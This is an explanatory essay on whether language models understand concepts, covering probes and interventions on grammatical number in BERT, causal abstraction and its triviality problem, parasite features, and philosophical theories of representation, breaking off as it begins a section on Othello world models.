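# When does an AI model understand a concept? Criteria beyond decoding and causal intervention

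## Decoding, intervention and the meaning of understanding

Whether a machine can understand anything is an old question in philosophy. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made it partly an experimental question, because researchers can record what happens inside them. Interpretability, the field that studies this internal activity, relies heavily on two techniques. Decoding recovers a concept from the activity. For example, a researcher can tell from the numbers inside the network alone whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In causal intervention, the researcher alters the activity during a run to see how the output changes. Both techniques work for many concepts, and people who say that a model "knows" or "understands" something often point to such results. The dispute is over whether these results are enough to show understanding, and what would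 be enough if they are not.

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, transforms the result and passes it to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples until the network does its task well. For most language models the task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The numbers a network computes between input and output are its activations. Unlike the weights, they change with every input. BERT, a much-studied language model that Google released in 2018, has twelve layers, and at each layer every token of the sentence has its own list of 768 activations. BERT was trained on a slightly different task, filling in blanks in a sentence.

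### Singular and plural in a language model

An English verb agrees with its subject in number, so "The keys to the cabinet" continues with "are". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses this phrase to explain a standard test of grammatical ability. The noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is". Modern language models mostly get such sentences right. To do so, they must somehow carry the information that "keys" is plural forward to the verb, and researchers can look for that information in the models' activations.

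The usual instrument is a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a property. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, trained probes on BERT. They ran the model over Wikipedia sentences with labels for the number of the subject, saved the activations at the noun, and fitted a classifier of the form

p(singular) = σ(θ·r + b)

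Here r is the list of 768 activations, θ is a list of 768 weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only θ and b, not BERT. At the noun, probes recovered grammatical number almost perfectly at every layer. At the blank where the verb belongs, they recovered nothing at the input, since the blank looks the same whatever the subject is. They recovered more as the layers progressed, and by the middle layers almost no uncertainty remained.

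So the information is there. To find out whether BERT uses it, Lasri and colleagues took it away. The weights θ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's answer depends only on how far r lies along that direction. They subtracted that part of r:

r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ

A fresh probe can often still find grammatical number along another direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe succeeds. For nouns, this took 17 to 70 directions, depending on the layer. The experimenters then ran the rest of BERT on the altered activations and checked whether it still preferred the right verb. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

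| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions at the noun lowered the score by 6 points at the input and not at all at later layers, so general damage does not explain the drop from erasing number. The table shows information moving from the noun to the blank. The verb depends on what is stored at the noun in the early layers and at the blank by layer 10. At layer 10 a probe can still decode number at the noun almost perfectly, but erasing it there does not affect the verb.

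A drop in accuracy after erasure shows that something useful has gone, but it is compatible with several views of what that was. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, therefore tried to reverse number in BERT. They found up to eight directions that carry it and subtracted a multiple α of the activations' component along them. Setting α = 1 erases the component, while α = 2 produces a mirror image, which ought to encode the opposite number. Their strongest results came from α = 5. The test offered two verbs, "is" and "are". A model without any information about number would be right about half the time, so accuracy near zero means that the model is consistently choosing the verb for the opposite subject. BERT was right in 91.7% of cases before the intervention and wrong in 84.6% after they altered all positions at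 layer 8. Applying the same change to words other than nouns and verbs did not hurt BERT's predictions for those words, while a change along eight random directions made them much worse. This is causal efficacy in a fairly demanding sense, because altering the state changes behaviour in the way that its supposed content predicts.

Newer and larger models behave similarly. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single direction that controls subject-verb agreement in each of six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", flipping that direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. With the direction flipped throughout text generation, one model continued the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created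 equal".

Interventions can also mislead researchers about what an internal state represents, even for a concept as simple as grammatical number. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied Pythia-70M, a small open model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation list as a short list of active "features" from a large dictionary. Removing the plural features from a subject noun made the model produce singular verbs, and similar results held in two larger models. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs whenever the experimenters switched it on. But in sentences like "The man that the dog bites", it normally followed the number of "dog". The model did not use it for the agreement between "man" and the later verb, though switching it on could easily disturb that agreement. Solinsky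 and Pakhomov concluded that researchers must also check how a feature behaves without intervention. Another feature, which could have been mistaken for a general plural feature, responded specifically to plural nouns for human beings, such as "children".

### Why a property can be decodable and unused

In BERT, information about the noun remains at layer 10 after the model has used it in earlier layers. A network may also encode a property that its task never required. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs with singular subjects, so grammatical number could not help with the task. They then probed the networks on sentences with singular and plural subjects. For one architecture, the probe identified subject number with 78.8% accuracy, compared with 79.5% when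 the network had trained on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences (guessing would give 50%). Such networks start with word embeddings, ready-made lists of numbers for individual words, which already reflect grammatical number. This partly explains the result, since networks that started from random embeddings gave clearly lower probe scores, though still above chance.

The probe itself can also produce misleading results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the target property, such as a word's frequency when the target is its part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. Linear probes are popular partly because they are less able to do this.

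*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates the possibilities with the example of a rat in a maze. The rat's brain may carry information about the texture of the walls. That information may or may not be useful for finding food, it may or may not be in a format that other parts of the brain can use, and the rat may or may not act on it. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a brain state could carry exactly the information the rat needs, in a convenient format, and still have no effect on where the rat goes. A probe tests whether information is present, and a linear probe tests whether it is in a convenient format, but only an intervention bears on whether it is used.

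Decoding and control also diverge for more consequential concepts than number. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer factual questions wrongly. They ranked the model's features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that both lists shared flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that were prominent only in the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) reports a starker result from Pythia models at several stages of training. Probes could decode the target variable from very early in training, yet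 pushing activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. This was the simplest possible push, at a single layer, so the result does not prove that the models ignored the information, but it does show that one can infer little about control from a good probe.

### Two ways to predict a fall

Decoding and intervention both succeed for grammatical number in BERT. Whether BERT therefore understands the difference between singular and plural depends on what understanding is. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target. It sets out the main views of that relation without defending any one of them.

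The working example has two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of distances observed at particular times, such as one second and two seconds. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, which gives about 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. The formula leaves out air resistance, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP for times that are in the table. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. Two imaginary scientists accept all these facts but disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because it scored higher. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because of what is inside it.

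Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having the right internal representations, algorithms or other internal properties, and test scores are at best a sign of them. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers. This difference would remain even if the two programs gave identical answers to every test question. One might object that EQUATION's formula is strictly false of objects falling through air, but philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Because science is full of idealisations, such as the frictionless plane, some conclude that understanding does not require accurate representations. Others reply that when an idealisation helps, its inaccurate part is not what makes it helpful.

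A more serious difficulty for model-based accounts is that an internal structure might exist but do nothing. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

Ability-based accounts avoid the difficulty by identifying understanding with what a system can do. Few people who hold such accounts would treat a high score on this test as enough, since an ability normally extends beyond the questions on one test. If it were enough, Dr Benchmark would be right and LOOK-UP would win. But when both programs are asked about a fall of 1.5 seconds, which is not in the table, EQUATION answers 11 metres and LOOK-UP has no entry. An ability-based account that gives weight to new cases therefore also favours EQUATION, without examining how either program works. Such an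 account still has to settle how far the ability must extend beyond the observed performance. If EQUATION does well in a vacuum, it is unclear whether it understands falling objects or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Scores can also mislead. Millière and Buckner point out that a language model may pass a benchmark because it met similar items in training and then fail on trivial variations, and that it may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question.

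One can add to either account the requirement that the model or the ability came about through suitable contact with the target. Arguably, an image classifier's "class 949" is a class of strawberries because the training pictures for it showed strawberries. With this requirement, the verdict on the two programs depends on facts that the example leaves open. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they link it directly to actual falling objects, air resistance included. It may then have some narrow understanding of those falls, though hardly of gravity. EQUATION's history is unspecified, but its formula is good evidence that real measurements shaped it at some point.

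The other possible addition is to require subjective experience. This has some appeal for targets such as love or grief, but it does not help much in choosing between two predictors of falling distance. Chen and colleagues suspect that even where experience matters, it may be a cause of understanding rather than part of it, for example because it is the only way to acquire the right internal model.

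### What counts as understanding and what is a sign of it

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could run tests for years without agreeing, because they disagree about what the tests are for. A constitutive criterion states what understanding consists in, while an evidential criterion identifies something that makes understanding more likely. The same fact can play either role. A law student's score in the bar examination is ordinarily evidence, because people who score well have usually also learned to reason about new cases, which is what the profession cares about. A language model can get the same score without that ability, so inferring understanding from the score is reasonable for students but needs a separate argument for machines.

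The role of probes and interventions also depends on the account of understanding. On an ability-based account, both are indirect evidence, useful for predicting what a system will do in untested cases. On a model-based account, both are evidence about the internal properties that make up understanding, and an intervention can also show that a structure affects behavior, which a probe cannot. Reversing BERT's encoding of grammatical number reverses the number of the verb, so BERT uses this encoding, unlike the person whose brain encodes Newton's law but never uses it. But a state that reliably controls one output is a very modest internal property, and proponents of the model-based account still have to specify which internal properties amount to understanding. Chen and colleagues name this as a major unsolved problem for the approach.

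It also matters which system and which target a claim is about. "Language models understand grammar" is a claim about a whole class of systems. Other claims concern a particular trained model, that model with access to tools or the internet, or a model and its human user as a unit, and evidence for one need not support the others. Hao and Linzen obtained similar results with 25 versions of BERT that started from different random weights, which supports a claim about BERT models of that size and training. Their sentences followed a uniform template, and the choice was between "is" and "are". That task is much narrower than grammatical number in general, which is itself different from the idea of there being more than one of something. In English, for example, "scissors" takes a plural verb even when it refers to a single pair.

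Suppose a claim names its system and its target, a probe can decode the concept, and reversing the decoded state reverses the behaviour. Understanding still requires something more, perhaps that the state have a function. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes representations as internal components whose function is to encode information and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. A state with a function can fail to perform it and so misrepresent. Or the missing part may be the state's connections with everything else the system does. The experiments on number did not test whether the state that selects "are" also plays a part when a model concludes that whoever lost the keys lost more than one key. If all we knew about a person was that one spot in their brain controlled their verb endings, we would not credit them with a grasp of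 plurality on this ground alone, but it is much harder to say which further fact would be enough.

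## Untrained networks that pass causal tests

Reversing BERT's encoding of grammatical number shows that one internal state controls one choice of verb. Researchers can also test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. They write down the algorithm's intermediate steps and check whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. But a network can pass this test before it has learned anything, so passing alone doesn't show that it works through those steps or has the concepts they involve.

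### Three equality gates

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains the test with a task that psychologists use on children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. If the first pair is two diamonds and the second is a smiling face and a frowning face, the answer is no, because the diamonds match and the faces do not. If the first pair were two different shapes, the answer would be yes. Chimpanzees and young children can do this with some help from symbols, but pigeons have not been shown to. Psychologists regard the task as a sign of abstract thought because it concerns a relation between relations.

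A circuit of three gates solves the task. Each gate takes two binary values and outputs 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The inputs A₁ and A₂ stand for the two shapes, and A₃ and A₄ for the two faces. Gate B₁ compares the shapes, gate B₂ compares the faces, and gate C compares the outputs of B₁ and B₂ to give the answer.

Suppose both faces are smiling, so B₂ is 1. An experimenter can override B₂ and hold it at 0. B₂ then no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, but the rest of the circuit runs as before, so C outputs the answer that would be right if the faces differed. If the shapes match, the answer changes from yes to no.

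An interchange intervention sets a gate to the value it would have had on another input. In the table, the experimenter runs the circuit on a base input and a source input, then repeats the base run with B₂ set to its value from the source run.

| Run | A₁, A₂ | A₃, A₄ | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (no) |
| Source | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (no) |
| Base, with B₂ from the source | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (yes) |

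The answer is no for each input but yes for the mixture. If the same swap inside a neural network also produced a yes from two inputs that each get a no, that would be surprising unless the network had something like B₂.

Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. Let L be a network and H an algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if there is a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a matching translation ω from interventions on one to interventions on the other, such that

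τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Running the altered network and then translating the result gives the same thing as running the correspondingly altered algorithm. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network for which this is easy to see. One pair of its units computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the two inputs match, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. So the pair of units corresponds to B₁, and the translation only has to check whether the two are equal.

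Trained networks are rarely so tidy, because they spread information about a variable over many units that also carry other information. Researchers therefore first re-describe the activations with an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns one list of numbers into another of the same length. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

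In practice, researchers keep the network's weights fixed and train φ so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. They score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on held-out examples for which the two answers agree. In a network trained on the same-or-different task, earlier experiments by Geiger and others found no groups of units that corresponded to the gates, but a rotation of the activation space was enough to reveal the gates.

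### Any network, any algorithm

The definition does not limit how complicated φ may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test excludes almost nothing. For any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions, some alignment map gives a perfect match under interchange interventions. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
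- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm, with the steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second one. Transformers are the architecture of today's language models. Sutter and colleagues concede that some networks cannot produce every output, though language models seem able to in practice.

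Roughly, the proof works because activations that differ for every input can label the input. A complicated enough φ can convert that label into the value of the algorithm's variable and put the value in its own coordinate. A swap then produces a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces, and φ⁻¹ can map that combination to activations that lead to the required answer. The network therefore needs only distinct activations for each input and some activations that lead to each output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

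The theorem as stated does not cover untrained networks, because they do not solve the task, but the experiments do. One used a task called indirect object identification, in which a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and later breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm records in one inner variable whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced, then outputs the other name. The networks were Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. With a second neural network as φ, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models of every size with random weights. The algorithm could also be aligned with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million weights, which never learn the task, though less well than before training.

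The other main experiment used the same-or-different task, with lists of four numbers as the objects. The network was small, with three layers, and was more than 99% accurate after training. With the most complex maps, accuracy under swaps exceeded 80% even when the network's weights were random. For the trained network, linear maps reproduced an earlier finding that the gates are much harder to locate in the third layer than in the first. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so it is unclear how much the earlier finding revealed about the network.

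Training did reduce how complex a map had to be. The largest Pythia model began to master the name task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results throughout, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training advanced, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in parallel with the model's own performance. Simpler maps also gradually improved in the small network. This suggests asking how simple a map can be while still matching the algorithm, rather than whether any map matches.

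Sutter and colleagues found that idea appealing but could not justify it formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task. Earlier researchers had the same problem with flexible probes. They proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but did not agree on one.

Finding a map can also be much harder than proving that one exists. For the same-or-different task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies the first object into an inner variable and then computes the answer in one step. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the activations did contain the object's identity, but the map φ was too small to use it.

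### Rocks and programs

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, gave arguments, now called triviality arguments, against the naive view that a physical object runs a program if its successive states can be paired with the program's successive states. A rock warming in the sun goes through a succession of states. If we pair the first with "add 2 and 2" and a later one with "4", the naive view implies that the rock has added 2 and 2.

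The usual reply is to require more of the pairing. David Chalmers argued in 1996 that the object must have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the computation, with the right causal relations among them. The rock fails because nothing about it determines what it would have done if the sum had been 2 + 3. Causal abstraction likewise requires distinct variables and the right result when interventions set them to other values. Geiger and colleagues therefore read the theorem as a stronger triviality argument. If φ is unrestricted, then under mild conditions every network implements every algorithm.

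They are willing to accept that conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation. The map gives an experimenter perfect control of the network in the algorithm's terms, at least in principle, and they do not see what else a purely causal account could require. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains something.

Their example is a second circuit for the same-or-different task. One large gate takes all four inputs and computes the final answer in a single step. A side gate compares the two shapes, but nothing depends on its output. One can formally translate this circuit into the three-gate circuit by defining B₂ as 1 whenever the side gate and the large gate agree. But setting B₁ to 0 then requires rebuilding the large gate so that it ignores the shapes and outputs 1 when the faces differ. If a child solved the task this way, we would hesitate to explain her success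 by saying that she notices whether the faces match.

So even if a network implements the algorithm that compares two relations, this may be no evidence that it has the concept of sameness. Causal tests can bear on understanding only if they are combined with a further condition that untrained networks fail. The literature contains three main candidates for this condition.

### Allowing only linear maps

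Sutter and colleagues' 2025 proof relies on non-linear maps, so the obvious response is to forbid them. The usual reasons for preferring linear probes also apply to maps. Researchers have found linear encodings of many variables in language models, and on the name task, results from the linear maps, not the non-linear ones, tracked what the model could do.

However, networks can store some information non-linearly. Small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols can store each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude, so a symbol that occurs at several positions has the same direction each time. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable encoded non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but a linear test would miss one. A rule against non-linear maps would then deny that a network has a concept because of how the network stores that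 concept.

Linear maps can also find things that are not there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, looked for a rule that no competent speaker of English follows: a masculine subject takes "is", and a feminine subject takes "are". An invented case with two coordinates shows how a test could nevertheless appear to confirm it. Let x be −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and suppose that x has no effect on the verb. Let y control the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". Both subjects are singular, so let y be −0.5 for both. Now let the alignment map pick out the diagonal between the two axes, and swap the man's component along the diagonal for the woman's. The two points differ by 2 along x, and therefore by √2 along the diagonal. Moving the man's point by that amount adds 1 to each coordinate:

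(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

Now y is positive, and the verb changes to "are". Gender seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model never uses gender for that. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, which combines a direction that only distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

If y had been −3, the same swap would not have been enough, and the map would have had to magnify the difference, which linear maps can do in general but pure rotations cannot. The experimenters used rotations followed by an arbitrary invertible linear transformation of two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, rotations alone had some effect on the nonsensical gender task, and the extended maps had a strong effect across layers on sentences not used to fit them.

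The same thing happened with a hypothesis that, unlike the gender rule, is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark of interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models have a similar variable. If they do, replacing the carry with that of a sum such as 18 + 11, which has none, should turn 91 into 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations had failed to locate the variable in it. The extended maps succeeded. When the experimenters removed the two-dimensional space that the map had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing random spaces of the same size. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer by ten. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the two corresponding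 directions could coincide.

Llama may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a non-linear form. A small drop in accuracy is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The experiments also don't discredit results from ordinary rotations. Sutter and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for rotations too, but under stricter assumptions.

Researchers also disagree about what makes such a match spurious. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described similar illusions, in which an intervention exploits a direction disconnected from the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also partly overlap with such directions. Sutter and colleagues think the problem is that the two directions involved are unrelated in the model's normal operation. They don't give a general definition of this independence, but they offer two conditions, either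 of which they think is usually sufficient. The first is that the two features are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are. The second is that moving along one direction does not affect how the other works. Applying the first condition requires a prior view of how a competent model would do the task, which is what the test was supposed to reveal.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

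### Predicting behaviour in new cases

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a mapping by what it predicts. We usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do elsewhere, or after more training. Suppose a child passes the same-or-different test with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she really uses the three-gate algorithm, she should also pass with shapes and arrows, because she only has to feed the arrows into the comparison that B₂ stands for. If she fails, she at best represented sameness within a limited domain.

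The untrained Pythia models fail this requirement. Without intervention, they do not complete the sentence with "Juana", so the algorithm does not predict their ordinary behaviour. It matches their behaviour only after interventions made through a map trained to produce that match. The maps can also generalise poorly. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low.

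Geiger and colleagues support the requirement by citing experiments by Huang and others, in which causal variables found using only linear maps helped predict how a model would perform on variants of a task. In one experiment, the task is to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variant changes the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Models tended to answer correctly when the new input engaged the mechanism they already used. A concept ought to work this way, because someone who understands "between" does not have to relearn it for each currency.

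It is less clear how much the new cases must differ from the training examples. The high scores on untrained networks also came from held-out examples, but these resembled the training examples, and Sutter and colleagues do not know why the maps generalised that far. A held-out test set is therefore not enough, though changing the names was enough to show that a map did not generalise. There is no general rule for how large a change between these two a serious test needs.

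Some false mappings will also make correct predictions in many new cases. The gender rule makes false predictions about Pythia, which has no tendency to write "the woman are". But an algorithm with a carry variable correctly predicts Llama's answer to almost every two-digit sum, and so does any other correct method of addition. To distinguish these methods, one would have to look at cases where they predict different things, such as the model's rare mistakes. If Llama failed to add a carry, its answer should be too low by exactly ten.

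Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on mappings to depend on the kind of system, the task and what the investigator wants to explain. This is reasonable for explanation but harder to accept for understanding, since we do not normally think that whether a student understands subtraction depends on what her examiner wants to find out. One could reply that success on new cases is evidence of understanding but need not be what understanding consists in.

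### Functions acquired in training

The remaining candidate is training history. Perhaps a network's states can represent something only if its weights have their values because those values reduced the error on some task. An untrained network's weights come from a random number generator instead.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, one of the three authors of the paper on the equality gates, had earlier proposed three conditions for representation in language models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate them for a pattern of activations h(x) and a property Z:

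- Information: h(x) and Z have enough mutual information, I(h(x); Z), for a probe to recover Z.
- Use: the model uses this information for its task, so removing it makes performance worse.
- Misrepresentation: h(x) can be wrong about Z. If x lacks Z, then patching in information from an input that has Z should predictably make the model more likely to treat x as having it.

An untrained model can meet the information condition, since its activations differ for different inputs. It fails the use condition, at least for the tasks people care about, because it has no performance to lose. The misrepresentation condition is harder to apply. In this form, it is another causal intervention, so an untrained network could pass it given a sufficiently flexible map. The swap changes the network's behaviour, but there has to be some reason for calling the new behaviour a mistake.

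Philosophers illustrate this problem with a frog whose brain enters a certain state when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. The frog snaps at both. When it snaps at a bee, it seems to have mistaken the bee for a fly. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents flies or bees, and the frog has made no mistake. As Millière and Buckner explain, a theory on which a state is never incorrect doesn't distinguish a representation from a mere effect.

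The same difficulty arises in the equality task. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that behaves like the three-gate circuit except on one pair of unequal objects, where it enters the state that normally accompanies sameness and gives a wrong answer. Another algorithm, with a gate that outputs 1 for equal objects and also for this pair, fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network misrepresents nothing. To say that it misrepresents the pair, as we naturally would, we have to prefer the three-gate circuit even though it fits slightly worse.

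Many philosophers solve the frog's problem by asking what the state is for. Natural selection preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so its function is to respond to flies, and it malfunctions when it responds to a bee. Training can give a language model's states functions in the same way. A model that writes "The keys to the cabinet is" assigns too little probability to "are", the word that usually follows in its training text, and the optimiser changes the weights to raise that probability. If this process shaped a state because the state helped match verbs with their subjects, its function is to track the subject's number. The state is then wrong when it indicates plural for a singular subject, even if that regularly happens in sentences with a plural noun just before the verb.

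An untrained network has no functions of this kind, so nothing in it can be correct or incorrect, even if it passes swap tests. The condition also gives a reason to reject parasite features. Training may well have given the model a state that distinguishes men from women and another that controls verbs, but it did not select the first for its effect on the second, because English verbs do not agree with gender. Interventions alone do not reveal what training selected a state to do. But removing the supposed carry variable hardly affects Llama's arithmetic, which is at least a sign that training did not select that variable for addition.

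What a state has the function of representing depends on how the model was trained. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for tracking the grammatical roles of words, which is a function within language, but does not obviously reward it for tracking the keys and cabinets those words refer to. The philosophers Mollo and Millière argue that later stages of training can give states the function of representing things in the world. When developers fine-tune a model on human preferences, they favour factually accurate answers, so the process selects internal states that help the model get the world right. More tentatively, they think that training on text alone may be enough in a closed domain such as a board game. If they are right, a model does not need cameras or a body to represent the world, and having them would not guarantee that it does. Their argument is about which functions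 training could confer, so showing that a particular state has such a function would require further evidence.

Millière and Buckner describe a way to test whether a state misrepresents something, given a view of what it is supposed to represent. Suppose a model produces a plural verb after a singular subject. A researcher first checks whether a probe classifies the activations as singular or plural. If the result is singular, the model seems to have had the right information, and the error probably arose in later processing. If the result is plural, the researcher shifts the activations towards singular and leaves other information intact. If the verb then becomes singular too, there is some evidence that the model made the mistake because an internal state represented the subject as plural. Unlike the interventions on BERT, which made correct predictions wrong, this test would correct the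 model's own mistakes.

The test does not show that the state has a function, because the researcher has assumed that the state is about the number of the subject. Someone who thinks it is about the number of the most prominent nearby noun could describe the same result without calling it a mistake. Selection does not always decide between such descriptions. Flies, food and small dark moving things occurred together in the frog's past, so it is not obvious which of them its brain state has the function of detecting. Deciding is easier for language models, because researchers can search the training text for sentences in which the subject and the most prominent nearby noun differ in number, or train a new model on text they have chosen.

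A more basic objection is that history seems to be the wrong kind of fact to determine what a model represents. Suppose the random starting weights of a Pythia model happened to equal those of the fully trained version. The two models would complete every sentence and respond to every intervention identically. Yet on the historical view, only the trained model would represent anything, including whether a subject is singular or plural. Donald Davidson imagined a similar case in the 1980s, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact double of him. People who identify understanding with an ability will say that the two models understand equally well. They can still accept training history as evidence of understanding, because in practice no network acquires such abilities by luck.

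Other accounts try to allow for error without appealing to a system's past. Buckner has proposed that a state represents whatever the system's error correction is disposed to make it indicate better, so what it represents depends on where learning is heading. This would distinguish a model at the start of training from a rock, but it is unclear how it applies to models whose weights no longer change. Baker and colleagues describe two other ways to define errors, relative to an assumed task or relative to a format that the rest of the system can use. For example, if only linearly decodable information counts as usable, the best linear decoder will still make some mistakes, and these may count as misrepresentations. But a linear decoder will also make mistakes on a network with random weights, so this second standard cannot distinguish trained networks from untrained ones.

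*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible, but keeps similar conditions on information and use. Harding wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so the possibility of misrepresentation should not be one of the signs we use to identify a representation. It also objects that Harding's conditions are relative to a task, which suits particular experiments but is undesirable in a general theory.

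Even with all three conditions and a suitable history, the bar for representation is low. A thermostat meets it, though few people would say that a thermostat understands temperature. It carries information about a room's temperature and uses it to control the heating. If someone holds a candle under it in a cold room, it turns the heating off, and we can call this an error because its makers gave it a function.

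## Board games, taxi routes and orbits: testing for a coherent world model

A person who understands a city or a game has many representations that constrain each other. If she thinks the library is north of the station, she should also think the station is south of the library. A thermostat represents only one thing, so its states can be neither coherent nor incoherent with each other. Perhaps a network understands a domain only if its internal states form one coherent picture of it.

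Researchers usually discuss this as the question of whether networks have world models. Yildirim and Paul define a world model as a representation of a domain's entities, relations and processes that preserves their structure and affects behaviour. Millière and Buckner start from this definition, as do Chen and colleagues. A road map preserves structure because the distances between its points correspond to the distances between places. As with algorithms, some correspondence of this kind exists between almost any two things, so Millière and Buckner add that the system's success must depend on the correspondence.

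### Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only where each new disc went, so to know which moves are legal, one has to work out which discs have changed colour since the start.

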